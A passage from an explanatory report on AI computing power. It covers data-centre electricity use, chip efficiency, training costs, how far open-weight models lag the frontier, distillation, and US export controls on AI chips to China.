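Two sites that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrate the change. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had the computing capacity of 200,000 H100s and a power capacity of 278 megawatts, or about 1,400 watts per H100 equivalent. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and a power capacity of 946 megawatts, or about 630 watts per H100 equivalent. These power figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,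 2026* (2026) puts about 80 percent of such estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the improvement is probably real but its exact size is uncertain.

### Faster chips and shorter numbers

Nearly all of the gain comes from faster chips. By the doubling times above, an Nvidia chip's 16-bit speed grew by about 62 percent a year, its price by 15 percent, and its power use by about 5 percent, which means power use doubled every 15 years. To make chips faster, manufacturers fit more and smaller transistors onto each one and devote more of them to multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates training.

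Lower-precision arithmetic also makes chips more efficient. A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying 16-bit numbers, and the chip has half as much data to move, so it can do about twice as many operations with the same power. Developers trained most recent models in 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia has also trained a model in an 8-bit format.

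EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice, because coarser rounding can make training less effective and chips may spend more time idle. Its optimistic scenario spreads a single doubling over five years, which raises the yearly improvement in energy efficiency from 33 to 52 percent. A developer can make each switch to a shorter number format only once, and the formats cannot keep getting shorter.

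Statistics on computing power also differ in how they treat lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no improvement. A FLOP count gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore reach a given FLOP total in about half the time on the same machines, though the resulting model may be slightly worse than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

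### Peak speed and delivered work

Training never reaches a chip's published maximum speed. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 40 percent of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, far more slowly than arithmetic speed. A chip with twice the peak speed may therefore do less than twice the work, depending on the model, the software and the network connecting the machines.

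Some marketing figures are much less representative of typical use. Nvidia has advertised the B200 as 25 times as energy-efficient as the H100 for certain inference tasks. EPRI uses the 62 percent gain for large training runs, which developers had already optimised heavily on older chips.

Chips also use less than half of a data centre's electricity. For a facility built around Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 for the other parts of each server, by 1.14 for network switches and similar equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The facility therefore uses 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 40 percent of the total. Better cooling or networking can save electricity even if the chips stay the same.

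### The electricity for one training run

These quantities are enough to estimate how much electricity a training run uses:

energy = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per joule × utilisation) × facility overhead

An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, or 4.9 × 10^11 at 35 percent utilisation. At that rate, the chips in a 10^26 FLOP training run use about 2.04 × 10^14 joules. An overhead factor of 2.5 raises this to 5.1 × 10^14 joules, or about 142 gigawatt-hours at 3.6 × 10^12 joules each. Over 100 days, that is a steady 59 megawatts for about 33,000 chips and their supporting equipment.

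| Chip | Peak FLOP per joule | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Power for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as efficient as an H100 | 0.7 × 10^12 | 283 GWh | 118 MW |
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 142 GWh | 59 MW |
| B200 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 87 GWh | 36 MW |

The table assumes the same utilisation and overhead for all three chips. A developer with the less efficient chip and only 59 megawatts could still do the run, but it would take 200 days.

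The electricity needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls faster than chip efficiency improves, because training also takes fewer FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year and chip efficiency by 40 percent, a developer starting a year later could match the model with 14 megawatts, and one starting three years later could do so with less than 1 megawatt. A cluster that small would be much harder to detect from its power use than the 25-megawatt clusters inspectors might hope to find.

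### Larger runs use up the savings

Leading developers have not used better chips to cut their electricity use. The table below compares hardware gains with growth in electricity demand, using estimates from Epoch AI and EPRI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar spent on chips | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| Computation per joule, widely used AI chips | 1.4× | Since 2019 |
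| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.2× | 2018–2025 |
| Computing power of the new chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the cost of a training run grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold. The power a run needs grows more slowly than its cost because developers have also lengthened their runs, which spreads the same energy over more days. EPRI divides fourfold annual growth in compute by 1.26 for longer runs and by 1.4 for more efficient chips. This gives 2.27-fold annual growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold growth EPRI measured.

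Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020 and drew 4.8 megawatts during training, while xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and drew about 110 megawatts. Training compute rose about 1,100-fold, while power rose 23-fold. Most of the increase in power came from using more chips, because the power each chip draws grows by only a few percent a year.

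Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the same pace. Many recent ones lasted around 100 days, and a developer whose run took more than 14 or 15 months would lose to a competitor who started later with better chips and methods and finished at the same time. EPRI therefore expects the length of runs to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, so more of the growth in compute has to come from larger clusters. It also assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. On these assumptions, power per run grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 or 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is more than half of what all US data centres drew on average in 2023. The forecast does not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it becomes much less reliable if developers respond to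 the limit on run length by accepting slower growth in compute.

Construction is broadly keeping up with the forecast for 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment in November 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

It is less clear whether single training runs are growing as fast as the sites, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. On H100s, such a run would need at most 59 megawatts for 100 days, about a twentieth of what New Carlisle can draw with cooling included. Experiments and inference also use capacity. The fivefold trend in training compute is an average since 2020, and Anson Ho's 2026 review suggests it may overstate the current growth of final runs.

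Economists call it a rebound when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. If a data centre already draws all the power its grid connection allows, chips that do twice as much per joule let the owner do twice as much computation for the same electricity bill. EPRI therefore warns that a breakthrough in energy efficiency could speed up the growth of training compute instead of reducing demand for power. It also notes that all the large US cloud companies announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model that January.

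Buyers of Google's TPUs are getting both more chips and better ones. Shipments through the chip designer Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 50 million in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026. These figures show that growth has exceeded the efficiency savings, but not how much of the growth the savings caused, because investors might have paid for larger training runs anyway in the hope of better models.

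The rebound helps regulators enforce compute-based rules at the frontier, because developers who use their efficiency gains to run more computation keep building sites large enough for regulators to find.

Total demand is growing as well. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours (range 521 to 843), or 11.8 percent. The forecast depends most on the assumptions about how hard servers work when running inference and how much power they draw when idle. Higher values for both raise it by more than 20 percent.

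### Cheap energy and scarce connections

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing leading models. Yet *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity supply as the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. A developer can afford the energy long before it can get enough power delivered to one place.

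The run of 10^26 FLOP would use 142 gigawatt-hours, less than a thousandth of what US data centres used in 2024. At 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US household rate, that electricity would cost about $23 million. The run would also take about 80 million chip-hours, which would cost around $450 million at the rental price used earlier for GPT-4. Chips half as efficient would add another $23 million for electricity, raising the combined cost by about 5 percent. But they would need 118 megawatts in one place instead of 59, which a local grid may not be able to supply. This trade-off matters for countries that have plenty of electricity but cannot buy the best chips.

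Before a large new customer or power plant connects to the grid, the operator simulates how it would affect the flow of electricity and works out which lines and equipment need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but is too slow to connect them. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, data centres had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, while that grid's record demand was 85.9. Many requests are speculative or duplicate, since operators handle them in order of arrival and charge little for a place in the queue. The backlog therefore exaggerates real demand, but serious projects still wait behind the others.

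A company with enough money can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own power. When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, the H100s for the 10^26 FLOP run would be worth about $870 million, and they would stand idle while the developer waited for a connection. Paying several times the usual price for electricity would make sense if it let the run start many months sooner.

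*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) sets out Epoch AI's case that US power supply will probably keep up with demand. Energy is cheap compared with chips, so anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. US generation has not grown for decades, but demand had not grown either, and real electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. This suggests that generation stalled more because the US did not need extra power than because it could not build the capacity. On-site gas turbines can provide power quickly, as xAI showed when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Solar power with batteries could also contribute, although current batteries discharge within a few hours.

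Electricity grids have to meet peaks that last only a few hours a year, so much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. The US grid could accommodate about 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres partly shut down during those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent. Ostrovsky accepts that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run that needs more power than the largest US plant can supply, roughly 7 gigawatts, could use several linked sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas.

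The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Works in Progress and Epoch AI both blame slow grid connections more than a lack of energy, and CSIS also stresses how quickly a data centre can get power. Epoch AI's case is strongest for companies that can spend billions on chips and build their own generators. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable, and it can harm people who live nearby. Concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines. A smaller company that wants its own large site may lack both the money and the local support to generate its own power.

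Most newcomers do not need a new grid connection, because they can rent chips in a data centre that already has one. The power they need to match a given model also falls each year. Slow grid connections are a bigger obstacle for companies trying to extend the frontier, which need hundreds of megawatts or more to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Even for them, the delay is limited, as Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

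## Who can afford to build a frontier model

A frontier model has to be among the best of its time, and building one has become more expensive every year. The argument against compute-based rules relies on the claim that falling costs soon let outsiders reach abilities that only the leading companies had. That is largely true for a fixed ability. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai, whose budget is a small fraction of OpenAI's, released GLM-4.7 in December 2025. The model took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

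### How an efficiency gain reaches different developers

Pilz and colleagues analyze how cheaper training affects three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to extend the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, spend considerable sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, have very little to spend.

Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance a given budget can achieve (the performance effect). Both effects describe the same shift in the curve relating performance to training spending, so neither occurs without the other.

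Suppose a model with some new ability X would cost $10 billion to train today, and the cost of any given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, the combined rate for chips and widely shared methods. A leader that spends $1 billion per model can afford to train it after about a year and a half. A company that spends $10 million must wait 4.6 years for the cost to fall a thousandfold, and a research group with $100,000 must wait 7.7 years. By the time the $10 million company can train the model, the leader will have had X for three years, and the leader's $1 billion will buy a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

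Pilz and colleagues therefore expect leading developers to discover most new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to reach them later. They want leading developers and governments to use the interval to test for dangers and prepare defences. In cybersecurity, a leading developer's model might find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. The interval may help much less in biology, because even a very good protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

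This order of discovery has exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small laboratory could be the first to build a specialised biological tool of that size. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task has little room to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings a useful improvement.

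The model rests on three simplifying assumptions: every actor's budget stays constant, efficiency gains reach all actors equally, and each actor can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues relax all three later in their paper, and none holds today.

### A $100 million model three years later

If efficiency gains reached everyone, the cost of training a model with an existing ability would fall very quickly. For example, if a training run costs $100 million today, the computing speed that a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold a year, and training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then the same ability would cost $100 million / (1.49 × *g*)^3 after three years.

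| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (better chips only) | $67 million | $45 million | $30 million |
| 2.23× | $30 million | $9.1 million | $2.7 million |
| 3× | $22 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 10× | $6.7 million | $450,000 | $30,000 |

Published estimates of how fast costs fall range widely enough to include factors of both 2.23 and 10 a year, which after three years give costs that differ by a factor of 90. At the slower rate, the cost would be $2.7 million, which a start-up with modest funding could pay. At the faster rate, it would be $30,000, which a single university laboratory could afford.

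One historical case fits the slower rates better. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. That is a 3.2-fold fall in cost per year from chips and methods together, close to the 3.3-fold fall in the table's second row. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models and relies on Mosaic's own claim.

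### Why a small developer may not get the full discount

Leading companies used to publish their methods. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. Pilz and colleagues think improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Some improvements also work best in large training runs, so a small developer that learns of them gains less.

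Secrecy delays copying but doesn't prevent it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that something is possible seems to help followers a great deal. But they still have to work out which details matter and do their own training runs, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models.

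The table also leaves out most development costs, because it covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
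| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If a small developer divided its budget as MiniMax or Z.ai did, a final training run of $1.1 million would mean spending $5 million to $9 million on computing.

A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and without that estimate its share falls to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to show whether imitation saves most of the cost of research, but two firms well behind the frontier still spent more than three quarters of their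 research computing on work other than final runs.

Wages don't fall with the price of computing. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four large models, including GPT-4, when employees' stock is counted. At the study's median pay of about $330,000 a year, ten people would cost $3.3 million a year, three times as much as the $1.1 million training run. A small team could hire people for less, but probably not those who know the leading developers' methods.

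The cost of buying the hardware is a much larger obstacle than the cost of using it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and networking for GPT-4 cost $800 million, while the training run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. Renting avoids the initial outlay, but at public cloud prices the run would have cost roughly twice that $40 million.

### The rising price of the frontier

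The assumption that budgets stay constant is least accurate for the largest training runs. Their cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year in Epoch AI's recent estimate, and 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 in the study by Cottier and colleagues. At those rates, a developer that spent $100 million on a leading model would need to spend between $1.4 billion and $4.3 billion three years later to keep its position. By then, an outsider could reproduce the original model for perhaps $1.1 million.

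An outsider with a fixed budget falls further behind the leaders in ability and also takes longer to match each new frontier model. If frontier costs rise by a factor of *r* a year and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of *c* a year, this delay grows by log *r* / log *c* years every year. If *c* is 4.5, the delay grows by about seven months a year when *r* is 2.4 and about ten months when *r* is 3.5. To keep the delay constant, the outsider would have to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do.

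The compute used in final training runs may no longer be growing at the historical rate, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. But growth in total spending on computing has not slowed. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

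Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 58 percent of its quarterly revenue of $17 billion, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. That is about $108 million a day, more than the entire training run in the example, though it includes the cost of answering customers as well as research. The company also has commitments of about $895 billion under purchase and lease agreements. Revenue from customers helps Anthropic pay its bills, but a newcomer without such revenue would need investors willing to cover comparable bills for years. Even China's six leading AI firms have only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

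The leaders have used this spending and better methods to make faster progress. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is consistent with the performance effect, although growing budgets also contributed.

### How far behind the followers are

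Open-weight models give the best public evidence on companies behind the frontier, because most leading companies keep their best models closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time from when a closed model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were published. He uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

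By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, but 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

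Most other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in early 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities.

| Measure | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Progress Index (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo at release, Progress Index (Raschka) | 175 days |
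| Epoch Capabilities Index, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber abilities, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

The choice of test accounts for some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. A general index can also rank the same models differently from one version to the next. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

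The lag of open models also depends on when it is measured. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests into a score on which the best model of each period gets close to 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had reached 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5, but by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. The newsletter Interconnects calls the position of open models "perpetual catch-up".

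All of these delays are shorter than one would expect from the gaps in computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold shortfall in training compute should take about two years to close, or one year if it improves tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, eleven times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch index less than six months after GPT-5's release.

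Part of the explanation may be that the leaders can do more than their public models show. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a leader that spends most of its computing on experiments and customers uses only part of its advantage in any one training run. Some followers also score higher than their models' general ability warrants because they tune to benchmarks. But followers can also improve their models by training them on the output of the leaders' products.

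### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to predict its answers. The teacher may have learned to solve these problems through expensive reinforcement learning, in which most attempts failed. The student is trained mainly on the successful solutions and only has to imitate them.

DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba in this way. Epoch AI reports the scores below for a mathematics competition (AIME), a set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA).

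| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Alibaba's own version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47 percent on GPQA, so distillation added about 15 points. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9, or roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of R1's training compute and, at $2 per chip-hour, about $1,500 of H100 time. The $1,500 excludes the cost of generating the tokens and, more importantly, the cost of training R1 and Qwen.

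The gains from distillation look smaller across a broad range of abilities. The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they came from, do worse on tasks that require much factual knowledge. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold but cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. He calls the evidence patchy, and it mixes savings in data with savings in model size.

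Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. Those exchanges may have yielded as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount in the R1 example. If the accusation is right, some of the most successful followers reached their position partly by training on the outputs of a leader's model.

A follower that relies on distillation cannot start until a teacher model exists, and the teacher's owner can restrict access by blocking suspicious accounts or selling its best model only to selected customers. The owner could also release nothing, in which case followers would have to discover the new abilities themselves. A teacher's answers also don't contain everything that made it good, so followers still need their own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Interconnects'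 *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may gain a further advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

Distillation therefore helps followers catch up with leaders sooner, but they still depend on them. A distilled model's low training cost is evidence that copying is cheap, but it is a poor guide to what the same developer would have to spend to reach a new ability first.

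### Building a model and downloading one

Most people who use a near-frontier model did not train it. Some use it through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and cut off access. Others download an open-weight model, which they can run and modify without anyone's permission, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position.

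The open-weight lags measure how soon outsiders can download an ability, but are a poor guide to how soon a small developer could build it, because the companies at the top of the open-weight rankings are not small. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent over $100 million on research computing in about a year, and Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies.

Large models are expensive to run even when anyone can download them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, they take up 3 terabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model in memory therefore takes at least 38 H100s, or five standard servers of eight, and at 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $1 million. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips and their cost, with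 some loss of quality. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay for that, and anyone else could rent the machines.

Smaller models run on ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top gaming GPU, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. For example, the 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and frontier models have since improved a great deal at long tasks, where it may be harder for small models to match them.

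These delays are much shorter than the three-year gap between the leader and the $10 million company in the earlier example. So the publication of weights is a more immediate problem than the falling cost of training for rules meant to keep most people from obtaining a dangerous ability. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost them roughly $1,000, and they did not have to train a model.

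Universities mostly download models rather than build them. The MIT team that studied how efficiency gains grow with scale had to extrapolate from very small experiments to the size of a notable model. A consortium with a large grant might reproduce a three-year-old model for around $1 million, but it could not study a new ability that way until long after companies had begun selling models that have it.

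Academics can do more by starting from someone else's model. In January 2025 researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B, made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further. It scored 60 percent on GPQA, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's version. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, used a training method that included distillation, and beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens.

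Work that builds on openly released models depends on decisions that a few companies can reverse. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Alibaba had also begun to favour closed releases. If enough companies did the same, outsiders would have to train their own models or keep using older ones, and the cost of training would again determine how quickly abilities spread.

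## Export controls and proposed international limits on computing power

Export controls and proposed treaties act on the chips themselves, so they depend more directly than other rules on computing power being scarce and countable. US export controls have helped keep China's supply of computing power well below that of the United States, yet Chinese companies still build models that are only months behind the leading ones. Treaties that cap the size of training runs would be harder to make work, because a cap fails if even one actor exceeds it undetected, while an export control can serve its purpose by slowing a rival down.

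### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls cover civilian companies as well as the armed forces. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's policy is to make its best commercial AI available to the military, so sanctions aimed only at the military would not work.

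In the first version of the controls, BIS underestimated how far developers could get with many weaker chips and relied too heavily on limiting the speed of the links between chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. BIS expanded the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 score about 15,800 (990 × 16), and the newer B200 scores about 36,000.

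Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, as the H200 does. It previously refused these applications by default, as it still does for faster chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits an exporter's shipments of a chip to China to half the number it has shipped to US customers. The exporter must also show that its sales to China won't delay US customers' orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

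BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all were as fast as an H200, they could carry out about 26 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days. But the records cover approvals rather than shipments, and in July a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. This may be partly because China has banned some US chips to promote its own, as *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes.

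A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as the easiest option for companies that cannot import them. BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

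According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

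A threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 35 percent utilisation, these chips would take just under five months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. As methods improve, the same number of chips will produce better models, so BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to restrict the same capabilities.

The rule also does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

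Smuggling further weakens the controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1,400 watts per H100 equivalent, the figure for xAI's first Memphis site, that would be about a million H100 equivalents. The estimate relies partly on private data. In public trade data, the value of servers China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending there. Some of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But many of the servers average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips.

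### How far electricity can replace better chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 system contains 72. The table uses SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates of 16-bit arithmetic speed and power consumption. The last two rows assume 35 percent utilisation and exclude cooling.

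| | Nvidia GB200 system | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak speed | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| FLOP per joule | 1.2 × 10^12 | 0.5 × 10^12 |
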